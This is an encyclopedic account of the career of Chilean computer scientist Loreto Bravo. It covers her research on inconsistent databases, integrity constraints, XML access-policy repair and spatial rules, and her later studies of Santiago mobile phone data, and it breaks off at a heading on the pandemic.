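# The career of Loreto Bravo, Chilean computer scientist

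## Engineering studies and the doctorate on inconsistent databases, to 2007

Loreto Bravo, listed in Chilean records as María Loreto Bravo Celedón, is a Chilean computer scientist who directs the data science institute of Universidad del Desarrollo (UDD), a private university with campuses in Santiago and Concepción. Since 2026 she has also sat on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence on AI for the UN's member states.

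Bravo's profile at the Chilean national research agency, ANID's *María Loreto Bravo Celedón*, lists a bachelor's degree in engineering science from Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in 2000 and a degree in industrial engineering, with a major in transport, from the same university in 2002. She then earned a doctorate in computer science at Carleton University in Ottawa, where Leopoldo Bertossi supervised her. She finished her thesis, *Handling Inconsistency in Databases and Data Integration Systems* (Bravo, 2007), in January 2007. She dedicated it to the memory of Javier Pinto, a professor she credits with encouraging her to pursue an academic career. Parts of each main chapter had already appeared in papers she wrote with Bertossi, one of which Pablo Barceló also co-wrote.

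### Answers from data that break the rules

A relational database stores facts as rows in tables. Its designers usually attach integrity constraints, which are rules the data should obey, such as that no two students share an ID number. When the data break any of these rules, the database is inconsistent.

Bravo gives several reasons why inconsistent databases arise even though database software can refuse an update that breaks a rule. Two databases that each obey their own constraints may violate them once merged. An organisation may want to impose a new rule on data it collected years ago. The software may also be unable to enforce the rule. For example, the commercial systems of the time could require every value in one column to appear in a column of another table only if that other column was a primary key, the column that identifies each row.

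Often nobody can clean the data. The person running a query may not have permission to change the sources, and the information needed to tell which row is right may no longer exist. Deleting every suspect row is always possible, but it also removes correct data.

Bravo's own example has two student tables. The first lists Paul and Josh, the second Ann and Ted, and no ID number repeats within either table. Merged, they give four rows, and the number 636 now belongs to two people:

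| ID | Name | Phone | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 636 | Paul | 2910357 | kept | deleted |
| 636 | Ann | 2910357 | deleted | kept |
| 531 | Josh | 3552487 | kept | kept |
| 313 | Ted | 4586844 | kept | kept |

The last two columns use a definition that Marcelo Arenas, Bertossi and Jan Chomicki gave in 1999. A repair of an inconsistent database D is a database D′ that obeys all the constraints and differs from D by a minimal set of changes. The changes are the rows that appear in only one of the two databases, (D − D′) ∪ (D′ − D), and they are minimal if no proper subset of them would produce a database that obeys the constraints. Deleting both rows for 636 would also satisfy the constraints, but it is not a repair, because deleting either row alone is enough.

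A consistent answer to a query is one that is the same in every repair. Both repairs give 2910357 as the phone number of student 636, so the number is a consistent answer even though each row that contains it is in dispute. The query for the student's name has no consistent answer, because one repair gives Paul and the other gives Ann. The consistent answer to whether there is a student called Paul is no, which means only that at least one repair has no student with that name. The answer is also no for Ann, even though student 636 has one of the two names in each repair.

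The repairs define which answers are safe, but nobody has to build them. The practical problem is to find the safe answers from the inconsistent data. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki's first method added conditions to the query so that an ordinary database system would return only consistent answers. It was fast, but it could not handle queries that check whether some matching row exists. Bravo set out to cover the constraints and data that people meet in practice, which meant dealing first with missing values.

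### Null values

A null value marks a value that is missing or unknown. Real databases contain many nulls, but the theory of consistent answers did not yet cover them. The SQL standard, the common specification for database query languages, gave three interpretations of the foreign key (a reference from one table to the primary key of another) but no general account that covered the other types of constraint.

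Bravo worked backwards from what commercial systems did. Take a table Course, which lists a course code, a professor's ID and a term, and a table Exp, which records how many times each professor has taught each course. The constraint is that every pair of course and professor in Course must also appear in Exp:

∀x,y,z (Course(x, y, z) → ∃w Exp(y, x, w))

Only the code x and the ID y occur on both sides of the arrow, so only those two columns are relevant to the check. Bravo's definition drops the irrelevant columns and lets a null in a relevant one excuse the row:

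∀x,y (Course(x, y) → x = null ∨ y = null ∨ Exp(y, x))

A row for course CS50 with no professor recorded passes. A row for course CS41 with professor 18 and no term fails if Exp has no matching row, because the rule does not involve the term. This second row would have passed under a looser definition that Bravo and Bertossi had used in 2004, in which a null anywhere in a row exempted it from every constraint. The new definition matches the behaviour of IBM's DB2 and its competitors on the constraints they support, and also covers many that they do not.

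With that settled, nulls could also be used to repair a database. In another of her examples, a registration table says that student 34 takes course C18, but the student table has no student 34. One repair deletes the registration. The alternative is to add student 34 to the student table, but the new row needs a name. Under the 1999 definition, every possible name yields a separate repair, so there are infinitely many repairs if the supply of names is infinite. When constraints refer to each other in a circle, adding one row may also require adding another. Andrea Calì and colleagues had proved in 2003 that the problem is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

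Bravo's repairs put a null where the name would go. Student 34 is recorded with an unknown name, and there are two repairs in all. Barceló and Bertossi had suggested using nulls this way in 2003 but did not formalise it. In *Semantically Correct Query Answers in the Presence of Null Values*, the 2006 paper behind this part of the thesis, Bravo and Bertossi explain that the method also works for circular constraints because a row with a null in a column is exempt from further checks on that column, which stops the chain of additions.

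The proof that the problem becomes decidable is short. Every repair contains only values from the original database, constants that the constraints mention, and null, so there are finitely many candidate databases. An algorithm can list them, discard those that break a constraint, then discard those that change the original more than necessary, run the query on the rest, and keep the answers they share. There are too many candidates for this to be practical on a real database, but it shows that the answers can always be computed.

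Null cannot satisfy a rule that requires two new rows to share an unknown value, such as a supplier and a contract with the same unknown number, because SQL never treats one null as equal to another. Bravo leaves such rules out of the thesis's general class of constraints. The treatment of nulls has nevertheless lasted, and *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) cites the paper sixteen years after it appeared.

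### Programs whose solutions are repairs

To compute consistent answers, Bravo used logic programs, which consist of if-then rules instead of step-by-step instructions. A stable model of such a program is, roughly, a set of facts that satisfies all the rules and contains only facts the rules justify. Some programs have several stable models, which makes them suitable for this task. In *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki had written programs whose stable models correspond to repairs, mainly for constraints that involve at most two rows at a time. Barceló and Bertossi then covered a wider class of constraints, but it still excluded references to rows with unknown contents.

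Bravo brought them in. Her programs attach a label to every row. For the registration example the central rule is:

Reg(x, y, fₐ) ∨ Student(x, null, tₐ) ← Reg(x, y, t*), not aux(x), x ≠ null

The right-hand side describes a violation in which a registration for student x is present (t*), x is not null, and the student table has no entry for x (aux(x) fails). The left-hand side lists the two remedies, making the registration false (fₐ) or making a student row with a null name true (tₐ). Each stable model contains one remedy. Other rules collect whatever is true at the end, giving exactly the two repairs. An answer that holds in all the stable models is a consistent answer.

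Bravo proved that the program's stable models correspond exactly to the repairs as long as the referential constraints do not form a cycle. When they do, the program may also produce models that are not repairs. The thesis shows that the cyclic case is solvable in principle but does not give a program that solves it, and she lists this gap among the open problems.

The method needs a lot of computation because the problem is hard. A problem is in NP if a short certificate is enough to confirm a "yes" answer quickly, and in coNP if the same is true of a "no" answer. The complete problems of each class are its hardest, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for them. Bravo showed that checking whether a database is a repair is coNP-complete. Deciding whether an answer is consistent is harder, complete for a class called Π₂ᵖ. Refuting an answer means guessing a repair in which it fails and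 then confirming that the guess is a repair, which is the coNP-complete problem again. These results describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the database when the query and constraints are fixed. For constraints that only forbid certain combinations of rows, such as the rule on student IDs, deciding whether an answer is consistent is in coNP.

### Merged sources and peers that trust each other

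Two chapters of the thesis return to the setting of the student example, which began with a merger. In a virtual integration system, the data stays in its original sources. A program called a mediator presents the sources to the user as one database and fetches data when a query arrives. Suppose one source holds the pairs (a, b) and (c, d), another holds (a, c) and (d, e), and the combined table should have only one second value for each first value. Each source follows this rule on its own, but the combined table breaks it because a is paired with both b and c. The consistent answers are therefore (c, d) and (d, e).

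The combined database is not stored anywhere, and the sources may be incomplete, so many combined databases could fit them. Bravo used one logic program to describe the smallest combined databases that agree with the sources, then a second to describe the repairs of each. She tried the method on DLV, an existing solver for such programs.

Peer systems have no mediator. Each peer keeps its own database, users query a single peer, and constraints link its data to that of its neighbours. Earlier work had assumed that the neighbours' data always takes precedence over a peer's own. Bravo and Bertossi let a peer declare, for each neighbour, whether it trusts its own data less than the neighbour's, equally, or more, which is the default. They first published the idea in *Query Answering in Peer-to-Peer Data Exchange Systems* in 2004, and it fills the last technical chapter of the thesis.

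A three-peer example from that chapter shows the effect of the setting. Peer 1 holds (a, b) and (s, t). Peer 2, whose data rank higher, holds (c, d) and (a, e), and a constraint says that peer 1 should have everything peer 2 has. Peer 3, whose data rank equal to peer 1's, holds (a, f) and (s, u), and another constraint says that peers 1 and 3 may not pair the same first value with different second values. Peer 1 must add both pairs from peer 2 and cannot change them, so (a, f) is dropped because it conflicts with (a, e). The pairs (s, t) and (s, u) also conflict, but they rank equally, so either may be dropped, and peer 1 has two possible versions of its data. A query for all of peer 1's pairs returns those found in both versions, which are (a, b), (c, d) and (a, e). In a simpler variant, peer 3 ranks higher and holds only (s, u), so peer 1 must drop (s, t) and only one version of its data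 remains. Peer 1 resolves these conflicts while answering the query, without changing any stored data.

For cases where a peer's neighbours have neighbours of their own, the thesis offers three definitions, which differ in how much the peers disclose. Peers can share their data, constraints and trust settings, only the possible repaired versions of their data, or only their consistent answers. The last two definitions did not yet work when the trust links formed a cycle.

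The definitive version, *Consistency and Trust in Peer Data Exchange Systems* (Bertossi and Bravo 2016), came a decade later and appeared in volume 17 of *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming* in 2017. Bertossi and Bravo rebuilt the framework on the null-based repairs of the thesis and proved that checking a peer's possible version is coNP-complete and that deciding whether an answer is consistent is Π₂ᵖ-complete. These are the same classes as for a single database, so trust does not raise the worst-case complexity. Checking is easier in the common case where peers only import data to supplement their own.

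### Correcting numbers instead of deleting rows

*Complexity and Approximation of Fixing Numerical Attributes in Databases Under Integrity Constraints* (2005), which Bravo wrote with Bertossi and with Enrico Franconi and Andrei Lopatenko of the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in Italy, is about correcting wrong numbers in a database rather than deleting the records that contain them. If a census form gives a household 200 children, for example, correcting the number is better than deleting the household. The four trace the work to Bravo's conversations with Alberto Mendelzon, a database researcher, and dedicate the paper to his memory.

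They measure each correction by the square of the change, multiplied by a weight for the column, and look for the repair with the smallest total. In one example, network links of type 0 carry at most 1,000 units and links of type 1 at most 1,500, but a row has 1,100 units on a type 0 link. With the example's weights, lowering the flow to 1,000 gives a total of 0.1 and changing the type gives a total of 1, so the best repair is to lower the flow. With equal weights, which the rest of the paper assumes for simplicity, lowering the flow would give a total of 10,000, and the best repair would be to change the type.

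Two repairs can also tie. In a second example, customers under 18 may not spend more than 25 on an item or 50 in the store. A 15-year-old has spent 52, with items at 27 and 26, and a 16-year-old has spent 51. Reducing all four amounts to their limits gives squared changes of 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. Raising the first customer's age to 18 and reducing only the second customer's total gives 9 + 1 = 10. The tie leaves it unclear whether the first customer's age or amounts are wrong, so again only the values common to both repairs are safe, such as the second customer's total of 50.

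The complexity results are mostly discouraging. Bertossi and colleagues show that when constraints involve sums or counts across rows, it is undecidable whether any numerical repair exists. Their proof encodes the question of whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. For simpler constraints, which forbid certain values or combinations, deciding whether a repair exists within a given distance is NP-complete, and no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best repair unless P equals NP.

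They did find a useful exception, which applies when corrections never create new violations. This holds, roughly, when each adjustable column has limits in one direction only and columns that link rows stay fixed. One can then list every violation, list every candidate change to a single row with its weight and the violations it removes, and look for the collection of changes with the lowest total weight that removes them all. This is the set cover problem, which has good approximation methods. In this case, those methods guarantee a repair whose total weight is within a constant factor of the minimum.

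### The cost, and later answers to it

The main limit on this approach is the amount of computation it requires, and much of the research since has looked for ways around it. Bourgaux surveys the results in *Inconsistency-Tolerant Semantics Based on (Preferred) Repairs*, lecture notes from 2025. One shortcut queries only the rows that every repair contains, which gives a subset of the consistent answers. Another accepts any answer that holds in at least one repair, which gives a superset. For constraints that forbid combinations of rows, deciding whether an answer is consistent remains coNP-complete, while both shortcuts reduce to an ordinary database query.

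The shortcuts reduce computation, but the student example shows their drawbacks. No row for student 636 is in both repairs, so the cautious shortcut discards both rows and loses the phone number, the loss Bravo wanted to avoid. The bold shortcut keeps the number but reports both Paul and Ann as the student's name. The reduction in computation also disappears for broader constraints. Where a rule can require one row or another to be present, Bourgaux puts the cautious shortcut in Π₂ᵖ, the same complexity class as consistent answers. Where a rule can require rows with unknown contents and repairs may fill in any value, consistent answers are still undecidable. Bravo's nulls avoid that result by changing what counts as a repair.

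Another line of research reduces the number of repairs that count. Bravo had proposed this in her conclusions, suggesting that users be able to state preferences, such as deleting rows only if no insertion would work. Bourgaux describes several such schemes, which use weights on rows, rankings between conflicting rows or explicit preference rules. If the university trusts the table that lists Paul more than the one that lists Ann, only one of the two repairs remains, and a query can again return a name for student 636. Preferences do not make the computation easy in general. One variant, the grounded repair, is a single set of rows that every preferred repair contains, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time from the list of conflicts.

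## Research in Edinburgh and Concepción, 2007 to 2015

After her doctorate, Bravo moved to the University of Edinburgh, where ANID lists her as a research fellow from 2007 to 2008. She then returned to Chile and joined the engineering faculty of Universidad de Concepción, as assistant professor from 2008 to 2013 and associate professor from 2014 to 2016. According to the same record, her position at UDD began in 2015, so it overlapped with her last post at Concepción.

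In her thesis, Bravo took the integrity constraints as given and dealt with data that violated them. Much of her work in these years concerns the constraints themselves, which may be too coarse to catch real errors or may contradict each other.

### Rules that apply under a condition

Bravo, Fan and Ma, in *Extending Dependencies with Conditions*, a paper for the 2007 VLDB conference on large databases, use the example of a bank with branches in Edinburgh and New York. One table lists its interest rates:

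| Branch | Country | Account type | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | UK | saving | 4.5% |
| Edinburgh | UK | checking | 10.5% |
| New York | US | saving | 4% |
| New York | US | checking | 1% |

The rate for British checking accounts should be 1.5%, so the second row is wrong. Ordinary constraints miss the error because the table meets both of their requirements: every branch with checking accounts appears in it, and accounts of the same type in the same country have the same rate.

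A narrower rule catches it. For every checking account at the Edinburgh branch, the table must contain a row with Edinburgh, UK, checking and 1.5%. The table has no such row, so the branch's one checking account violates the rule. Adding the correct row without removing the wrong one would still break the rules, because British checking accounts would then have two rates.

This rule is a conditional dependency, an integrity constraint that applies only to rows that meet a stated condition. *Conditional functional dependencies for data cleaning* (2007) had already added conditions to functional dependencies, in which the values in some columns determine the value in another, as country and account type determine the rate. Bravo, Wenfei Fan and Shuai Ma did the same for inclusion dependencies, which require values in one table to appear in another. Conditional inclusion dependencies also help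 when moving data between databases. For example, the bank can require an account to appear in the new savings table only if its type is saving. An ordinary inclusion dependency would require every account to appear there.

Rules can conflict because their conditions include particular values. Suppose column A can hold only true or false, and there are four rules: if A is true, B must be b₁; if B is b₁, A must be false; if A is false, B must be b₂; and if B is b₂, A must be true. No row can satisfy all four. A set of constraints is consistent if at least one non-empty database satisfies all of them, and it makes sense to check this before running the rules on a large database.

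A second question is implication, whether a further rule already follows from the set and is therefore redundant. The difficulty of both questions depends on which conditional dependencies are in the set:

| Conditional dependencies in the set | Consistency | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Functional only | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Inclusion only | always consistent | EXPTIME-complete |
| Both | undecidable | undecidable |

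The results for functional dependencies come from earlier work. The proof that inclusion dependencies never conflict is simple. If every table contains every combination of the values that the rules mention and at most one extra value per column, any row that a rule could require is already there.

EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case. If no column is limited to a finite list of values, implication for conditional inclusion dependencies drops from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Implication for ordinary inclusion dependencies is also PSPACE-complete. Bravo and colleagues conclude that conditions do not add too much difficulty, since PSPACE-complete problems are already too hard to solve in practice.

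The undecidability matters more, because cleaning data usually takes both types of rule. For example, a functional rule may require the value a in column B of every row, while an inclusion rule requires any non-empty table to contain a row with b there. A non-empty table can satisfy either rule but not both. Since no algorithm can detect every such conflict, the three wrote heuristic programs that try to build a small database obeying all the rules. Finding one proves that the rules are consistent, but they may still be consistent if the programs find none.

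Floris Geerts joined them for a second paper. *Increasing the Expressivity of Conditional Functional Dependencies without Extra Complexity* (Bravo, Fan and colleagues, 2008) added exceptions and lists of alternatives to these dependencies. In New York State, for example, most cities have a single area code, but New York City and Long Island have several. The new rules can require one code per city everywhere except those two places, and require a New York City number to have one of five codes. A customer in New York City with area code 100 violates the second rule, which the earlier conditional dependencies could not express.

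Consistency remains NP-complete and implication coNP-complete. If any non-empty database obeys a set of these rules, some single-row database does too, so one row is enough to confirm that the set is consistent. The title slightly overstates the result, though. The older functional rules were easy to check when no column had a finite list of possible values, but the new rules can impose such a list themselves, which removes that easy case. Finding errors in the data is much more practical. The four showed that one pair of SQL queries can find every violation, however many rules there are.

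Ma, Fan and Bravo published the journal version of the work on inclusion dependencies, *Extending inclusion dependencies with conditions*, in 2014. In 2015, Ma, Duan and colleagues extended the conditions in both types of dependency to allow comparisons such as "less than" (*Extending Conditional Dependencies with Built-in Predicates*).

### Permissions that defeat a prohibition

Bravo's other project in Edinburgh, with James Cheney and Irini Fundulaki, was about database security. XML stores data as a tree of nested elements, and a write-access policy lists the changes a user may and may not make to the tree. In *Repairing Inconsistent XML Write-Access Control Policies* (2007), Bravo and her colleagues call a policy inconsistent if a user can achieve a forbidden change through a series of permitted ones.

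*Consistency and Repair for XML Write-Access Control Policies* (Bravo, Cheney and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a hospital where nurses may add and delete patient records but may not change a diagnosis. A nurse can still get around the rule by deleting a patient's record and adding it again with a different diagnosis.

Replacements create two more loopholes. If a user may replace A with B and B with C, a ban on replacing A with C has no effect. If a user may replace A with B and B with A, any ban on changes inside A or B fails, since the user can swap the element out and then swap in an altered copy. Bravo and colleagues proved that a policy is consistent exactly when it has none of these loopholes, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

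The result depends on three restrictions: the policy must refer to types of element in a fixed schema, no type may contain itself at any depth, and every permitted update must preserve the schema. With more expressive policies the problem becomes undecidable, because the permitted updates can simulate any computer program.

A repair here changes the policy rather than the data, and it can only withdraw permissions. The hospital could stop nurses from either adding records or deleting them. Bravo and colleagues think it more sensible to stop nurses from deleting records and have an administrator do it instead.

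Finding a repair that withdraws as few permissions as possible is NP-complete because of replacements. When a loophole comes from a pair of permissions, one to add and one to delete, withdrawing either closes it. But permitted replacements form a network of arrows between types of element, and removing one arrow may close several loopholes at once. Choosing the fewest arrows to remove is a known NP-complete problem.

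The 2012 article compares an exact method with faster approximations. The exact method is a logic program for DLV, the solver Bravo had tried in her thesis, and its best solutions correspond to the minimal repairs. On a schema with 500 elements, it did not finish within a minute, while the approximate algorithms took seconds. The approximations can remove more permissions than necessary. In one example, the simplest algorithm removes three replacement permissions when two would be enough.

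Ricardo Segovia, a student of Bravo's in Concepción, co-wrote this article, which also covers a wider class of schemas than the 2007 paper. In *Simplified Access Control Policies for XML Databases*, also from 2012, Bravo and Segovia turned to making the permissions easier to administer.

### Land parcels and buildings

In Concepción, Bravo began working with M. Andrea Rodríguez on databases that store shapes and locations. The software of the time could check that a shape was valid, for instance that a region had a closed boundary, but not whether it made sense given the other data. Their 2009 workshop paper, *Semantic Integrity Constraints for Spatial Databases*, proposed a language for writing rules for checking this.

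Their example has a table of land parcels and a table of buildings. Parcels may not overlap, every building must lie within a parcel, and the area recorded for a parcel must equal the area of its shape. The first rule is easy to get wrong. If its author forgets to specify two different parcels, the rule also compares each parcel with itself. Every parcel overlaps itself, so the table has to stay empty.

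Geometry can also make rules impossible to satisfy together even when they don't logically contradict one another. For example, the rules might require five separate regions and ten more, one for each pair of the first five, with each of the ten overlapping its own pair and staying clear of every other region. No flat map can satisfy these rules, for the same reason that nobody can draw five points on paper and join every pair with lines that never cross.

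Bravo and Rodríguez proved that checking whether a set of spatial rules is consistent is NP-hard, even without rules that calculate areas or compare ID numbers. Without those rules, the check takes polynomial time if the requirements for matching rows in other tables do not form a cycle. A longer version of the paper appeared in *Data & Knowledge Engineering* in 2012.

The collaboration continued after Bravo moved to UDD. The dblp computer science bibliography lists a 2019 article, *Query rewriting for semantic query optimization in spatial databases*, by Eduardo Mella, Rodríguez, Bravo and Diego Gatica in *GeoInformatica*. Semantic query optimisation uses constraints to replace a query with an equivalent one that takes less computation. With the parcel rules above, for instance, a search for buildings that lie within some parcel can skip the geometric test and return every building.

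### Sales counted twice

Bravo worked with Mónica Caniupán and Carlos Hurtado to apply repairs to data warehouses, which combine historical data from several sources for analysis. A warehouse arranges its data in hierarchies called dimensions, such as stores within cities. Bravo explains in the abstract of a talk that a dimension should be strict, meaning that each element has at most one ancestor in each category. For example, a store should not belong to two cities.

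Suppose one store with sales of 100 appears under both Santiago and Concepción, and another with sales of 50 appears only under Santiago. Warehouses save time by adding up stored totals. Here those are 150 for Santiago and 100 for Concepción, so the company's total comes out as 250 instead of 150.

A minimal repair removes one of the first store's two links, but the data don't show which one is wrong. A query for Santiago's sales returns 150 in one repair and 50 in the other. In a 2009 paper, Bertossi, Bravo and Caniupán defined the consistent answer to such a query as the smallest range that covers the results from every minimal repair, in this case 50 to 150. Under the thesis's definition, the query would have returned nothing. The company's total is 150 in both repairs, so it remains exact.

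In a 2010 workshop paper and a 2012 article, *Repairing inconsistent dimensions in data warehouses*, Bravo, Caniupán and Hurtado again used logic programs to describe the repairs. Placencia and colleagues at Universidad del Bío-Bío (2011) presented the Data Warehouse Fixer, a system that uses such programs to compute minimal repairs.

Finding a minimal repair is NP-hard when every element must also have an ancestor in each higher category. In 2013 Bravo, Caniupán and Juan Ramírez introduced extended dimensions to clean and query inconsistent warehouses. Ramírez and Arredondo (2016) tested a program that uses extended dimensions to produce a "compatible repair" in polynomial time, though the repair may not be minimal.

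### Grants, students and the Chilean database community

Universidad del Desarrollo's page on Bravo lists three grants from Fondecyt, Chile's public research fund. She was principal investigator on two, one for consistent access policies in XML databases and one for access policies over RDF, a format that stores facts as subject, relation and object. She was co-investigator on the third, which was about using integrity constraints in spatial databases.

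She began supervising students in Edinburgh, with Rahul Nawathye's 2007 master's thesis on approximation algorithms for data cleaning. In Concepción she supervised Dijana Blazina's 2010 undergraduate thesis, on a system for managing cathode shipments, and Segovia's undergraduate and master's theses of 2011 and 2012, both on XML access policies. ANID also lists Jorge Miranda as a master's student in 2013.

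That year Bravo and Bertossi contributed a chapter, *Generic and Declarative Approaches to Data Quality Management*, to a handbook on data quality edited by Shazia Sadiq. Data cleaning had traditionally relied on procedures written for a particular problem or field. Bravo and Bertossi favour declarative methods, in which people state the conditions that clean data must meet and general algorithms find the errors and possible corrections. When one of the bank's interest rates changes, for example, only one value in the rule has to be updated, and the detection program stays the same.

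Also in 2013, Bravo and Maurizio Lenzerini edited the proceedings of the seventh Alberto Mendelzon workshop on the foundations of data management, held in Mexico that May. Conversations with Mendelzon had led to Bravo's work on numerical repairs, and she had presented her first spatial and data warehouse papers at earlier editions of the workshop. The same year, the *Journal of Information and Data Management* published *The Chilean Database Group*, an overview Bravo wrote with Rodríguez, Marcelo Arenas, Pablo Barceló, Claudio Gutiérrez, Jorge Pérez and Juan Reutter.

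## Universidad del Desarrollo and its data science institute, from 2015

Bravo joined the engineering faculty of Universidad del Desarrollo (UDD) as an associate professor in 2015. The data science institute appears to date from the same year. Her UDD faculty profile lists it as a 2015 to 2017 project with Telefónica I+D, the phone company's research arm in Chile, and Corfo, the state development agency.

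Neither that profile nor ANID gives the date she became director. She held the post by 18 August 2017, when the university's rector greeted her by that title at the launch of a digital transformation centre in the engineering faculty (Valdés (2017), in *Discurso rector Federico Valdés Lanzamiento Centro de Transformación Digital*).

The partnership gave the institute access to the operator's records, and most of Bravo's research since then uses them. The institute also works on other subjects. According to Universidad del Desarrollo, institute researcher Karen Oróstica shares responsibility for building predictive AI models and coordinating clinical pilots in a medical project that Ricardo Armisén leads.

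### What a phone record contains

Bravo's database papers dealt with contradictions between facts stored in rows. A mobile phone record, by contrast, shows only which antenna served a device and when. Operators keep these records for billing and maintenance, so researchers have to infer everything else, including where the owner lives and whether the device is a person's phone or something else with a SIM card, such as a shop's card reader.

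Call records (CDRs) show a position only when someone makes or receives a call. Data-use records (XDRs) also cover apps and automatic downloads, so they are more frequent, typically one every 15 to 30 minutes. Both give the position of the antenna rather than the phone, and the antenna may not be the nearest one. Neither shows why someone travelled or whom they met.

### Pokémon Go in Santiago

Bravo's earliest phone study was a natural experiment, a comparison around an event the researchers did not control. Pokémon Go, a game in which players walk around to catch virtual creatures, came out in Chile on 3 August 2016. In *The Effect of Pokémon Go on The Pulse of the City* (2016), Eduardo Graells-Garrido, Leo Ferres, Diego Caro and Bravo asked whether the game brought more people onto Santiago's streets. The journal version appeared in 2017.

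They compared data-use records from the seven days before the release with those from the seven days after it. To exclude tourists and machines, they kept only devices that were active every day and downloaded between 2.5 and 500 MiB a day, which left 142,988. They then divided most of the city into 499 zones and fitted a separate regression for every minute from 6 am to midnight:

log E[X(t)] = log a + β₀ + β₁PoGo + β₂DayOfWeek + β₃LandUse + β₄PokePoints

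X(t) is the number of connected devices in a zone, and a is the zone's area. PoGo is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and PokePoints is the number of places in the zone where players collect items or fight. If the other terms are held constant, e raised to the power β₁ is the ratio of devices after the release to devices before it.

The increase in connected devices peaked at 13.8% at 12:31 pm, with a smaller evening peak of 9.6% at 9:38 pm. On working days the lunchtime increase was concentrated in the historic centre, while on weekend nights the increases were scattered around the city, often near parks and squares. Graells-Garrido and colleagues conclude that people fitted the game into their routines rather than changing them.

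The difference was statistically significant in 18 periods of the day, most of them a few minutes long. In three late-evening periods, there were about 5% fewer devices than before. With more than a thousand regressions, chance could account for some of the short periods. The two longest, around the lunchtime and evening peaks, lasted almost 50 minutes each and are harder to attribute to chance.

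More phones were connected in the week after the release, but attributing the increase to the game requires further assumptions. The records do not identify players or apps, there is no comparison city, and the data cover only one weekend before the release and one after. The team checked for football matches and cultural events and found that they made almost no difference. Another problem is that a device counts only around the times when it connects, so someone who was already outdoors could raise the count by starting to play.

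### Who meets in a shopping mall

*Shopping Mall Attraction and Social Mixing at a City Scale* (Beiró, Bravo and colleagues, 2018) used records from the same month to study whether Santiago's malls bring social classes together. Mariano Beiró of Universidad de Buenos Aires and Ciro Cattuto of the ISI Foundation in Turin joined Bravo, Caro, Ferres and Graells-Garrido, who had written the Pokémon Go paper. Beiró, Ferres and Graells-Garrido designed the experiments and analysed the data with Caro. Bravo's only listed role in the contribution statement is work on the manuscript.

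Malls suit this kind of research because they have their own indoor antennas, and a phone that connects to one is almost certainly inside. The 16 malls studied had 481 of these antennas. The team discarded devices that appeared in malls on more than ten days of the month, since these probably belonged to staff or were card readers. They took each remaining device's home to be the antenna it most often connected to first in the day, before 8 am, or last, after 10 pm. They kept the 387,152 devices for which this pattern was regular enough to trust.

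The records don't include income, so the team assigned each visitor the Human Development Index of their home comuna, Chile's smallest administrative unit. The index combines income, education and life expectancy. The team split visitors into five groups by index and calculated how over-represented each group was in each mall. For example, if a tenth of all visitors went to a mall but a fifth of the highest-index group did, that group's score there would be 2. To measure how much two groups mix, the team averaged one group's scores over the malls that the other visited. Random visits would give a value of 1.

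The three lower groups mixed with one another, and so did the two upper groups, but the two sets mixed little with each other. The top group was the most isolated. Even a high score means only that people used the same building during the same month, not that they met.

To explain who goes where, the team fitted a gravity model, in which the flow of visitors from area i to mall j is:

Fᵢⱼ = G · Mᵢ^α · Mⱼ^β / Dᵢⱼ^γ

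Mᵢ is the area's population, Mⱼ the mall's rental space and Dᵢⱼ the distance between them. The fitted exponents were α = 0.52, β = 0.49 and γ = 1.16. Doubling a mall's rental space therefore multiplies the expected visitors by about 1.4, while doubling the distance cuts them by more than half. Predicted and actual flows had a correlation of 0.67.

Adding a term for social attraction, the pull of malls with better-off customers, barely improved the model. Beiró and colleagues warn that this is partly because distance and social difference overlap in Santiago. If few people from a poor district visit a distant, expensive mall, the model can't cleanly separate the effect of distance from that of the mall's customers. Another of their models suggested that people who visit one mall tend to choose others with similar customers, but it was based on 51 pairs of malls and none of its coefficients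 was statistically significant.

Bravo also worked with Graells-Garrido and Vanessa Peña-Araya on getting planners to use such models. Their 2020 paper, which appears in Universidad del Desarrollo's *BRAVO CELEDÓN, MARÍA LORETO*, describes a four-step method for data scientists and transport specialists to develop a tool together. They applied it to a model that infers commuting trips and mode of transport from phone data.

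### Finding where people live

The mall study, like much phone research, depended on guessing where people lived. Researchers had mostly checked such guesses against census totals, which can match even when many individual guesses are wrong. *Evaluation of home detection algorithms on mobile phone data using individual-level ground truth* (Pappalardo, Ferres and colleagues, 2021) tested such guesses against real addresses. Luca Pappalardo of Italy's National Research Council, Ferres, Manuel Sacasa, Cattuto and Bravo obtained written consent from 65 Telefónica employees in Santiago to use their addresses and two weeks of their past phone records.

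The team compared 37 rules for picking a home antenna and counted a guess as correct if it was one of the three nearest to the address. They also tested control-plane records, which the network generates by itself, for instance when it hands a phone from one antenna to another. The table shows the share of homes found by four of the rules:

| Home is the antenna with the most | Call records | Data-use records | Control-plane records |
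|---|---|---|---|
| records, 7 pm to 7 am on weekdays | 37% | 69% | 66% |
| days with any activity | 40% | 66% | 63% |
| records at any time | 26% | 57% | 49% |
| records, 7 am to 7 pm on weekdays | 17% | 15% | 23% |

The best combination, data-use records from weekday nights, missed almost a third of the homes. If only the nearest antenna counts as correct, it found 45% of them. It also placed one person about 100 km from home. The weekday daytime rule did badly because it mostly finds workplaces.

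Call records, which most earlier studies had used, performed much worse than control-plane and data-use records. Control-plane records were the most numerous, at about 770,000 compared with 44,000 data-use records, but were slightly less accurate than the data-use records.

Pappalardo and colleagues also repeated the test with random samples of the records. A small fraction of the data-use records worked about as well as the full set, so researchers can ask operators for less data. The result also implies that deleting most of a person's records does little to hide roughly where they live.

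The sample of 65 employees with daytime jobs is small and unusual, and the rule would probably fail for night workers. *HoWDe* (2025) uses self-reported homes and workplaces from 4,599 people, though its location data is more detailed than what antennas provide. It describes a field that still has no consensus on which algorithm or settings to use.

### Movement during the pandemic

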